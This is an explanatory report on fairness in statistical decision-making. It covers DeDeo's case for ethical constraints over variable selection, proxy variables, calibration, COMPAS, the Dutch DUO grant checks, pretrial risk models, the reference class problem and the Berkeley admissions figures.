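# Ethical Constraints or Better Variables: Handling Discriminatory Predictions in Automated Decisions

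## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Banks, colleges, employers and courts rely on statistical predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a student will finish a degree or a defendant will commit another crime. These predictions are often less favorable to one racial group or sex, even when nobody intended that or used race or sex as an input. A common response is to change the data by removing a suspect variable, adding a better one or dividing people into finer groups. In his chapter "Wrong side of the tracks", the complexity researcher Simon DeDeo argued that no choice of variables secures fairness by itself. In his view, people must first decide which moral conditions a decision has to meet and then fit the prediction to those conditions, which sacrifices some efficiency. The chapter first appeared online in 2014. DeDeo revised it in 2016,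 the same year Sugimoto, Ekbia and Mattioli (2016) published it in *Big Data Is Not a Monolith*, a collection of essays on large datasets and society.

### From prediction to decision

A prediction, or score, is an estimate, usually a probability, of whether a person will show some outcome. A decision is what an institution does with that estimate. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how predictions are usually made and turned into decisions. An analyst collects records of past cases, each with a list of features (income, grades, address) and a known outcome. Training on these records produces a function that estimates how often people with a given combination of features show the outcome. Ideally, this estimate equals the conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y = 1 means,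 for instance, that the borrower repaid. The institution then picks a threshold and says yes to everyone whose score is above it.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, a threshold of 50% minimizes the expected number of mistakes. If a default costs a lender nine times as much as turning away a good borrower, the best threshold rises to 90%. When places are scarce, as with scholarships, the institution can instead rank applicants by score and accept from the top until the places run out.

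People also exercise judgement earlier, when they choose the outcome to predict. The textbook's *Introduction* gives the example of criminal risk scores. Developers cannot directly measure who committed a crime, so they use arrests, and discriminatory policing distorts the data the system learns from. Failure to appear in court is easy to measure accurately, but a defendant who could not get time off work has a better excuse than one who was avoiding prosecution.

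Even a faultless prediction does not settle whether the decision is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* considers a tool that wrongly rates more Black than white inmates as high-risk. This seems unfair to the Black inmates if a high rating keeps them in prison, but not if the same rating brings them helpful services.

### Protected characteristics and discrimination

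A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts people from using in decisions. US law also protects religion, disability status and place of birth, among others. People have used these traits as grounds for unjustified and systematic ill-treatment. A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that in many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon answered that it had chosen the neighbourhoods for cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. According to the *Introduction*, there would have been no similar outcry if the service had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit.

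Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women, which is direct discrimination. Its examples of indirect discrimination include an employer who fires everyone under 5′10″, so that many more women than men lose their jobs, and one who hires only people with a high school diploma where fewer Black than white people have finished high school.

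Intention does not distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. A misogynist might adopt the height rule to exclude women, and an employer with an unconscious bias might discriminate directly without meaning to. Philosophers also disagree about whether a justified rule can be indirect discrimination. If the employer is a fire department and the job really does require the height, some would say that the rule is not indirect discrimination, and others that it is indirect discrimination but justified. The definition above follows the first usage.

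The American law of disparate impact is changing quickly. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment (*Griggs v. Duke Power*, 1971) and in housing (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015), according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Credit regulations had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. But an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Two civil-rights and community-development organisations sued on 29 October, according to an announcement by NCLC, which represents them (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration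 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported the same month that the federal employment regulator was close to withdrawing its own guidelines. Many state laws keep the doctrine, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. DeDeo's argument is moral and does not depend on how these disputes end, though they affect which remedies an American lender may have to consider.

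### Base rates, calibration and errors

The base rate is the share of a group that shows the outcome being predicted. If 60 of 100 borrowers in a group repay, its base rate of repayment is 60%. Base rates often differ between groups, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

A score is calibrated if about 70% of the people with a score of 70% show the outcome, and likewise for every other score. A score can be calibrated for the population as a whole but not within a group, so analysts often ask for calibration in each group separately. Ordinary training tends to achieve this without special effort, as long as the features reveal group membership. *Classification* reports that when a standard model predicted income using census data from California, Texas and Florida, its scores were close to calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups, and for men and women. However,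 calibration describes the people who share a score collectively, and does not show what a particular person will do.

Two other standards apply to decisions. Equal selection rates (demographic parity) require that the same share of each group receive the benefit or burden. Equal error rates require that an institution misjudge people with the same true outcome equally often in each group. For example, among people who would have repaid a loan, the lender must reject the same share of each racial group.

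The best-known clash between these standards concerns COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending. COMPAS does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet the tool met the developer's measure of fairness, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were correct. When a group has a higher base rate of reoffending, more of its members will generally score above a fixed threshold, including more who would not have reoffended. Computer scientists then proved that when base rates differ, no tool can meet both standards unless its predictions are perfect.

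*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses a further problem caused by thresholds. Suppose the scores are the true probabilities and an institution applies the same threshold to everyone. The people it accepts from one group may have scores far above the threshold, while those from another group have scores just above it. The share of accepted people who succeed will then differ between the groups, even though every score was right.

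### Data slicing and ethical constraints

This report uses "data slicing", which is not an established term, to mean choosing, dropping or subdividing the variables and groups behind a prediction in the hope of making it fair. A lender slices data when it deletes race from its records, or when it deletes addresses because it suspects they are a proxy, a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic. What exactly makes a variable a proxy is disputed. The lender also slices data when it adds a history of rent payments or splits "self-employed" into a dozen trades. Splitting changes the reference class, the set of people whose records are used to estimate one person's probability of repaying. A self-employed plumber's estimate may be quite different when the comparison is with other plumbers.

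An ethical constraint is a condition that people set before they optimise the prediction, and that a decision must meet whatever the gain from breaking it. One example is "The same share of each group must receive a scholarship." A college that merely preferred equal shares would accept a gap between the groups in exchange for enough additional graduates, but a college under the constraint would not. The constraint reduces efficiency, meaning how much of the decision-maker's stated goal, such as loans repaid, it achieves with given resources.

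Deleting race from admissions data can be either data slicing or an ethical constraint, depending on the reason for it. An admissions office that does it because it expects fairer results is slicing data, and it should change course if the results are no fairer. If the office instead believes that judging people by race is wrong in itself, it has adopted an ethical constraint on its procedure, and the results give it no reason to stop.

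### DeDeo's argument

DeDeo writes that the difficulty he describes would remain even if the algorithms worked perfectly, well-meaning people used them, and everyone concerned had agreed to the use of their data. His argument can be stated as the following series of premises.

1. Innocent variables correlate with protected ones. The chapter's title comes from the American expression for the poor part of a town, with a railway line as the boundary. Where a town's residents live apart by race, an address gives information about race.
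2. Leaving the protected variables out therefore fails. The remaining variables still carry some of the same information, so predictions from them alone can still differ by race or sex.
3. Decision-makers sometimes need to know the protected variables. To correct for a correlation they must first measure it, and for that they need to know who belongs to which group. A blanket exclusion would also rule out harmless uses of the same information.
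4. Trained models give no causal account that citizens could debate. A model may predict accurately that one group will graduate less often and offer no explanation of why. The public then cannot judge whether the reason is an acceptable basis for a decision, which is why DeDeo wants models that refer to causes.
5. Decision-makers must therefore put a condition on the outcome. They choose what the decisions have to satisfy and adjust the predictions accordingly. DeDeo works through the case in which decisions show no correlation at all with protected characteristics, and derives a formula that achieves this with the least loss of predictive information.
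6. Doing so brings "(short-term) inefficiencies". The bracketed word leaves room for a separate claim of his about long-run prosperity.

The first two premises concern statistical patterns, which anyone with the relevant data can check. The fifth is a moral proposal that the earlier premises do not entail. Someone could agree that no selection of variables guarantees fairness and still favour using the most accurate prediction available, because they think that differences between groups are regrettable but that lenders and colleges are not responsible for repairing them. Someone else could look for a principled way to decide which variables are acceptable, without adjusting the outcome. The fifth premise follows from the fourth only if some correlations between group and outcome are objectionable even when the prediction behind them is accurate, and the institution making the decision is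 responsible for removing them.

DeDeo takes no side on whether outcomes ought to be equal. He notes that voters may prefer other values, and cites California's Proposition 209 of 1996 and the Michigan Civil Rights Initiative of 2006, which both forbade the use of race to rebalance college admissions. He offers complete decorrelation mainly as a limiting case for comparison, and calls it "at best a near-term solution" as a policy. An agency can see how far its predictions shift under complete decorrelation, and a large shift is a reason to investigate the source of the correlation.

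### A scholarship example

In one of DeDeo's examples, complete decorrelation would mean that knowing somebody had won a scholarship would reveal nothing about that person's race. An invented case with round numbers makes it possible to compare this condition with the alternatives.

A college has 500 scholarships and 1,000 applicants, and it wants to give the scholarships to people who will graduate. The college's efficiency is the number of scholarship holders who graduate. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and group membership is a protected characteristic. A railway line divides the town into northern and southern halves.

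| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| With high grades | 300 | 200 |
| With lower grades | 200 | 300 |
| Living north of the tracks | 400 | 100 |
| Living south of the tracks | 100 | 400 |

Regardless of group or address, 70% of applicants with high grades will graduate, as will 40% of the rest. Within each group, address is unrelated to grades. In group A, 80% of applicants live north of the tracks, whether or not they have high grades, and in group B, 20% do. The college can see each applicant's grades and address, and can ask about group membership, but it cannot know in advance who will graduate.

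## Leaving variables out of the model

Deleting race or sex from the data is the simplest way to keep it out of a decision. A clerk who does not know an applicant's race cannot treat the applicant worse because of it. DeDeo's first two premises imply that deletion is much less effective for a statistical prediction, because the remaining variables carry some of the same information. The size of the difference depends on which variables remain, and the evidence from real data is more mixed than the premises suggest.

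### How group differences survive deletion

Once an institution deletes group membership, its ideal prediction for a person is still Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), but x now covers only the remaining features. Two people with the same features get the same prediction whichever group they belong to. The average prediction for a group g is

Σₓ Pr(X = x | g) × Pr(Y = 1 | X = x).

Group membership no longer affects the prediction for a given x, but the share of people with each x still differs between groups. In the scholarship town, 60% of group A and 40% of group B have high grades. A college that predicts from grades alone will therefore predict an average graduation probability of 58% for group A and 52% for group B. These are also the groups' true graduation rates.

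Deletion can change the individual predictions too. For any x,

Pr(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_g Pr(g | x) × Pr(Y = 1 | x, g).

If people with the same features have different outcome rates in different groups, the prediction is an average of those rates, weighted by each group's share of those people. Suppose the college knows only addresses. Of the applicants living north of the tracks, 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B, so the predicted graduation rate in the north is 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 52% = 56.8%. In the south it is 53.2%. Address is unrelated to graduation within each group, but the predicted rate is 3.6 points higher for northerners because more of them belong to group A.

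Address is an unusually strong clue to group membership, but large datasets also contain many weak clues, and these add up. By Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds that a person belongs to group A by a likelihood ratio, which is the clue's frequency in group A divided by its frequency in group B. If the clues are independent within each group, their ratios can be multiplied together. Suppose two groups are the same size and each of a set of yes-or-no features is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing a person's group from one of these features is right 60% of the time, and no single feature would attract suspicion by itself. Going by the majority of 25 features is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 features this rises to about 98%. Real features overlap, so the gain from adding more is usually smaller.

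A model can make use of such clues even when its designers want equal treatment. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, build on a result by Divol and Gaucher about an institution that wants its predictions to have the same distribution in both groups but cannot see anyone's group when it makes them. The most accurate predictor that meets this condition depends on the quantity

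Δ(x) = Pr(+ | x)/p₊ − Pr(− | x)/p₋,

where + and − are the two groups and p₊ and p₋ are their shares of the population. Δ measures how strongly a person's features point to one group. In the scholarship town it is 1.2 for a northern address and −1.2 for a southern one, on a scale from −2 to 2. So the best way to equalise predictions without knowing people's groups is to infer the groups from everything else.

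### The practical proxy problem

In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls the difficulty of blocking these clues "the Proxy Problem". If programmers filter out race, training settles on whichever remaining feature best predicts the outcome, which may be the ZIP code. If they also filter out ZIP codes, another correlate can take over.

She gives the example of a program that classifies people as good or bad with computers. It compares each new person with the five most similar people in its records and assigns the label that most of them have. If the records include age, and most of the older people in them are bad with computers, the program will label a new older person the same way, even though no line of its code mentions older people. If the programmer replaces age with trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65, the labels stay much the same.

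Blocking every substitute would require knowing the substitutes in advance. The legal scholar Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, argues that this is rarely possible with trained models, because it is difficult and sometimes impossible to predict which proxies a model will pick up in training, or whether it will pick up any. Cofone would rather alter the training data than block parts of it. But Cofone also points out that substitution can happen only when the remaining data contain usable proxies. An institution that holds very little information about people may succeed in keeping race out.

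Johnson's larger worry is that the substitutes are often good evidence. She imagines a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and relies on publication records. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14–16% of the published papers, so relying on publication records still disadvantages them. If the department ignores publications too, it loses one of its main ways to identify strong candidates. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. She adds that the standard of a "strong" candidate comes from the same unequal profession, so part of the apparent loss in accuracy may reflect a narrow idea of merit.

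### Deleting variables in the scholarship example

The college can give out its 500 scholarships using grades, using addresses alone, or using no information at all.

| Information the college uses | Awards to group A | Awards to group B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, without group membership | 300 | 200 | 350 |
| Address only | 400 | 100 | 284 |
| None (a lottery) | 250 | 250 | 275 |

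When the college uses grades, it picks the 500 applicants with high grades, 300 from group A and 200 from group B. Of these, 70%, or 350, will graduate. Asking about group membership would not change whom it picks, because applicants with the same grades graduate at the same rate in both groups.

Suppose someone then objects to grades because they favour group A. The college deletes them and ranks applicants by the only variable left, their address. All 500 scholarships go north of the tracks, to 400 members of group A and 100 members of group B. The predictions for north and south differ by only 3.6 percentage points, but that difference decides every award because the college accepts from the top of the ranking. The result is less equal, because group A's lead has grown from 100 scholarships to 300, and less efficient, because 66 fewer scholarship holders will graduate.

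If the college deletes addresses as well, it has to hold a lottery. Each group can then expect 250 scholarships, and 275 of the holders will graduate. This is a wasteful way to reach equal awards, because the college can no longer tell strong applicants from weak ones within each group.

If the college had deleted addresses first and kept grades, the awards would not have changed, because address adds nothing once the college knows an applicant's grades. Whether deleting a variable helps, hurts or does nothing therefore depends on which other variables are still in use. The example proves only that deletion can backfire, and real cases are needed to see its effects in practice.

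### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch education agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who claimed it wrongly, DUO gave recipients a risk score based on their type of education, their age and how far their address was from their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived close to their parents scored higher, according to Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*. Officials selected students for closer examination, and an outside firm visited their homes or questioned neighbours. Students who failed the check had to repay money and could face a fine. DUO did not record anyone's migration background.

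In 2023, lawyers who defended students against DUO told journalists that 367 of their 376 clients, or 97.6%, had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO then commissioned to investigate. This figure covers only accused students who had gone to these lawyers, so it does not show how often DUO selected students with a migration background. It was still alarming, and the accusations were often wrong. Students won one in four court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

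DUO had no record of migration background, so investigators at first relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands gave Algorithm Audit group-level figures on the origins of students at different stages of the checks, for five years between 2014 and 2022. The education minister told parliament that the new findings suggested the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". Students with a non-European migration background had scored higher on the selection criteria.

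The minister had already stopped the use of the risk profiles in 2023 and ordered an outside inquiry, PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024). Based on its findings, the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) acknowledged in March 2024 that the checks had involved indirect discrimination. It also admitted that the agency and the ministry had maintained the process poorly and that the design had lacked a sound basis. The minister apologised on behalf of the government, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024). That November, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated European data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) called for strict regulation of all such profiling.

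The DUO case shows that an institution can produce a large disparity without holding any data on the protected characteristic. It is weaker evidence about accurate predictions, because officials wrote the scoring rules and the system did not learn from data. The internal inquiry found the statistical link between type of education and misuse of the grant too weak to justify that criterion. Officials' choices also contributed to the disparity. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that PwC found they carried out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived. Someone who favours better variables could fairly reply that DUO had used bad ones.

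The missing data on migration background did cause a separate problem, which supports DeDeo's third premise. DUO could not monitor a disparity it had no data on, and outsiders took almost a year to measure it properly. The minister's immediate remedy was to have the agency select students at random, so that all were equally likely to be checked, which corresponds to the lottery in the scholarship example.

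### Pretrial release in New York

Yang and Dobbie (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. When police in New York City arrest someone, a judge soon decides whether to release the person until trial. At the time of the study, the judge could legally consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Yang and Dobbie predicted this risk for 264,379 cases between 2008 and 2013, all involving Black or white men whom judges had released. White defendants failed to appear in 10% of cases and Black defendants in 16%.

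Yang and Dobbie used 11 inputs apart from race, including age, past convictions, past failures to appear, the type of charge and average income in the county of arrest. They chose these to resemble the inputs of a widely used risk tool that leaves out race for fairness. All 11 correlated with race, so an agency that deleted every correlate of race would have had no inputs left.

They then compared a model that included race with one that did not. In the model with race, being Black added 3.5 percentage points to the predicted risk of failing to appear, other things equal. When race was removed, the weights on other inputs shifted to compensate. A drunk driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points in the model with race and by 7.2 points in the model without it. About 12% of white defendants faced this charge, compared with 4% of Black defendants, so in the model without race the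 charge partly served as a sign of being white. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it also made a northern address valuable to the college.

Yang and Dobbie propose two remedies, both of which use race while fitting the model but not when scoring a defendant. The first, the "colorblinding-inputs" method, fits

risk = β₀ + β₁ × (other inputs) + β₂ × (race).

Because race has its own term, the weights β₁ do not absorb its effect. The analyst then scores every defendant using the population average for race, so two defendants who differ only in race get the same score. The other remedy is to fit the model on white defendants alone and apply those weights to everyone. This may help if, for instance, biased policing has made criminal records a less reliable guide to the behaviour of Black defendants.

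The table gives the simulated results if judges had released the half of defendants with the lowest scores. Black men made up 76% of the whole sample.

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

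Yang and Dobbie roughly estimate that using the colorblinding method across the city, instead of simply deleting race, would have released 3,500 more Black defendants over the period, with 76 more failures to appear. The advantage shrinks when judges release more people. At a release rate of 70%, the Black share is 71.8% with race deleted and 72.2% with colorblinding. The model fitted on white defendants does slightly worse than deletion at that rate.

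These results support the claim that deleting race leaves some of its influence in place, but they also show that deletion can remove much of that influence. Deleting race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and removing the remaining proxy effects added only 0.9, probably because these 11 inputs did not identify race very well. If they had identified it perfectly, deleting race would have changed nothing. An agency with hundreds of inputs would probably gain less from deletion than Yang and Dobbie's simulation suggests.

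Even after colorblinding, the Black share of those released stays below 76%, mainly because Black defendants were younger and had more past failures to appear, on average, and both raise the predicted risk. Yang and Dobbie do not regard this remaining gap as unwarranted. They acknowledge that biased policing may distort criminal records and that their method does not correct for it. Their data also exclude defendants whom judges detained, who had no chance to miss a court date. The method's legality is also uncertain. Yang and Dobbie argue that using race to fit a model is lawful if race never affects how the model treats an individual, but the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz say the procedure explicitly discriminates in order to prevent discrimination.

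In the scholarship example, the colorblinding method removes the entire proxy effect if the college has only addresses. Address doesn't help predict graduation within a group, so its weight falls to zero, every applicant gets a score of 55%, and a lottery replaces the 400–100 split. If the college has grades, the awards remain at 300 and 200, because grades predict graduation equally well in both groups and there is no proxy effect to remove.

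### Testing and repairing proxies

Someone might accept all of this and conclude that institutions have only been careless in deleting variables. They could instead test each variable rigorously for information about group membership and repair the ones that fail. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, November 2026) presents such a method. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has applied for patents on some of the methods and has a commercial interest in them.

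The usual tests measure how closely a variable correlates with group membership on average. Sharma's test looks for the single value, or range of values, that reveals the most. For a numerical variable such as income, an analyst might divide the records into ten equal bins and find the bin with the highest share of group members. The variable counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

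max Pr(member | X in bin) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio by which a clue multiplies the odds of membership. Fixing B rather than T applies the same standard of evidence to every group. A flat threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Proxies for small minorities would therefore almost never fail the test.

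A variable can reveal group membership in part of its range even when its average relationship with membership is weak. In one simulation, Sharma concentrated group members in a narrow range of a variable. They made up 20% of the population but 78% of the most revealing bin, yet the correlation between the variable and membership was only 0.02. A flexible model could detect and use this concentration, but an analyst who checked only correlations would miss it.

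Sharma repairs a variable that fails the test by adding a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other features. Sharma trains the corrections to make the most revealing bin less revealing while keeping the changes small. Training uses data on group membership, but the finished model does not need it. When strongly predictive simulated variables failed the test, their repaired versions all passed and kept 68–90% of the accuracy that deleting the variables would have lost.

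Sharma also tried the repair on Californian census data, in a model predicting who earns more than $50,000. The test identified education as a proxy for a racial category that the census calls "some other race", because members of that category were unusually common among people without a high school diploma. Deleting education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.) A repaired version using a neural network preserved between 51% and 89% of that difference in three of the settings tried, depending on how strongly the analyst penalised large corrections. Repair can therefore be better than deletion, although in this case deletion reduced accuracy only slightly.

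Users of the method must choose the number of bins, the penalty on large corrections and, where law or custom prevents them from recording race, a way to estimate it. Their most important choice is B. Sharma used B = 19 for the simulations but B = 3 for the census data, where education would have passed at the stricter standard of proof. Sharma says that B should reflect an organisation's position and expertise, and suggests taking reference points from variables that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores. A lender that follows this advice will measure new variables against its existing practice, and the test cannot show whether that practice is fair.

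In the scholarship town, 80% of northern applicants belong to group A, so address fails the test when B = 3 (a threshold of 75%) and passes when B = 19 (a threshold of 95%). Grades pass either way, since only 60% of applicants with high grades belong to group A. A college that set B at 3 would avoid the mistake of deleting grades and relying on addresses, but it would still award 300 scholarships to one group and 200 to the other.

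The test also examines variables one at a time, so it would pass each of the 25 weak clues described earlier. Each clue has a Bayes factor of only 1.5, but together they reveal a person's group about 85% of the time. Sharma acknowledges this gap. When creditworthiness differs systematically between groups, combinations of variables that reveal group membership may even be essential for predicting creditworthiness. Sharma says lenders should also check their decisions for disparate impact and act on what they find.

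## Dividing the data more finely

An institution can collect more information instead of deleting variables, including people's race or sex, and compare each person with a narrower group. Supporters of this remedy think predictions become unfair when a model lumps different people together. DeDeo agrees that knowing a protected characteristic can help. He imagines a hospital that allocates organs to two types of patient, each prone to a different complication. Medical tests are imprecise, so doctors who know a patient's type can better judge who will survive and pick the best candidates of each type. Some doctors defend using race in diabetes screening for similar reasons.

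The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high-risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the tool had used his sex. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average, but they disagreed about how COMPAS used this fact. The court decided that a tool that ignored sex would give less accurate scores for both men and women, and that sex was included to improve accuracy, not to discriminate.

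Evidence from Florida supports the court on accuracy. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares men and women in Broward County who had the same COMPAS score. Among those who scored seven out of ten, more than 60% of the men reoffended, compared with fewer than half of the women. A judge who read the score the same way for everyone would have overestimated the women's risk.

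Loomis also argued that the scores described groups, while he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to let a score determine the sentence. It also required a written warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. Accounting for sex narrows the comparison group, but Loomis also belonged to many other groups, and the court did not say which was the right one.

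### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite choices for an Englishman with tuberculosis, and neither shows which one he should follow. Philosophers now call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes, and the outcome is more common in some than in others, so the person's probability seems to depend on which class someone picks.

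In the scholarship town, consider an applicant from group B who lives north of the tracks and has lower grades.

| Reference class | Applicants in it | Share who will graduate |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 55% |
| Group B | 500 | 52% |
| Living north of the tracks | 500 | 56.8% |
| With lower grades | 500 | 40% |

Every figure in the table is correct. If the college scored all its applicants by any one of these methods, its scores would be calibrated.

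Requiring calibration within groups A and B narrows the choice a little. It rules out scoring by address, because 58% of northerners in group A graduate but only 52% of northerners in group B. It also rules out giving everyone 55%. But scoring by group alone still passes, even though it ignores everything else about a person, and so does scoring by grades alone. These two methods give the applicant 52% and 40% respectively. If the college ranked people by group alone, all 500 scholarships would go to group A, and 290 of the holders would graduate, 60 fewer than if it used grades.

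The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that every major theory of probability faces this problem, including theories that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. His response is to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. On this view, "52% given group B" and "40% given lower grades" are both right and do not contradict each other, but the college still has to act on one of them.

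### The heroin smuggler's sentence

In one criminal case, the choice of class could change the prison sentence by several years. Chief Judge Newman (1997) set out the facts for a federal appeals court in *United States v. O Shonubi*. In December 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York caught Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips. Federal guidelines punished uncharged drug offences as severely as proven ones, so the sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on those earlier trips, when nobody had searched him.

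Weinstein first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and imposed a sentence of 151 months. The last trip alone would have put Shonubi in a range of 78 to 97 months. The appeals court sent the case back because it wanted "specific evidence" of the earlier quantities. Weinstein then obtained records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period after swallowing heroin. They had carried 432.1 grams on average. A government statistician had a computer draw seven of these loads at random 100,000 times and calculated a 75% probability that Shonubi's seven earlier loads totaled more than 2,712.6 grams. Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams for all eight trips and imposed the same sentence.

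Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001), in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*, objected to the choice of class because Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably smuggles no heroin. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, answered that people had good reason to think being a Nigerian drug courier was relevant to how much he smuggled and collecting tolls was not.

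This rules out toll collectors as the reference class, but more plausible alternatives remain. The 117 loads all came from trips on which officers caught the smuggler, while Shonubi's seven earlier trips had gone undetected. If larger loads are easier to detect, the records overstate what he carried. The ideal class would have been undetected trips, but nobody has records of those. Weinstein instead used a class defined partly by nationality, although US civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin in many other settings.

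The appeals court rejected the sentence a second time, because the records showed what 117 other people had done and not what Shonubi had done. Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was also an estimate, since a chemist had weighed the heroin in four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Newman replied that the defence had not challenged this estimate, that it concerned the crime for which a jury had convicted Shonubi, and that all the balloons were his.

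Kotsoglou (2022) argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that no statistical principle can justify a rule requiring specific evidence, and that a legal system adopts one for moral and political reasons, out of respect for the individual defendant's autonomy. If so, records of 10,000 smugglers who resembled Shonubi more closely would not have answered the court's objection.

### Admissions at Berkeley

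The choice of groups also affects whether an institution appears to discriminate. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) divided the figures by department, since departments made the decisions. The table shows the figures for the six largest departments.

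| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and a slightly lower one in the other two. Their overall rate was much lower because most of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, compared with 7% of the women. If men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, with each department's admission rates unchanged, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

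The figures for each department are the better evidence on whether admissions committees treated women worse than men who applied to the same department. But they leave out anything that happened before women and men applied. Bickel and his colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. A university also decides how many places each department can offer, and a comparison within departments cannot detect bias in that decision.

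Dividing the data further, for example by qualifications, could change the conclusion again. If the 108 women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, an admission rate of 82% might conceal discrimination against them. The table does not include qualifications. Even if it did, someone would have to decide, on grounds other than admission rates, which qualifications justify a difference between men and women.

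### Using the narrowest class

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) explains why institutions cannot base a prediction on literally everything they know about a person. A class defined by every fact about someone contains only that person, and a class of one supports no statistical inference. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

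Franklin makes this advice more exact by defining a feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and adds information beyond the other known features. The right class is everyone who shares all of a person's relevant features. In the scholarship town, group and address add no information once the college knows an applicant's grades, so the applicant's probability is 40%.

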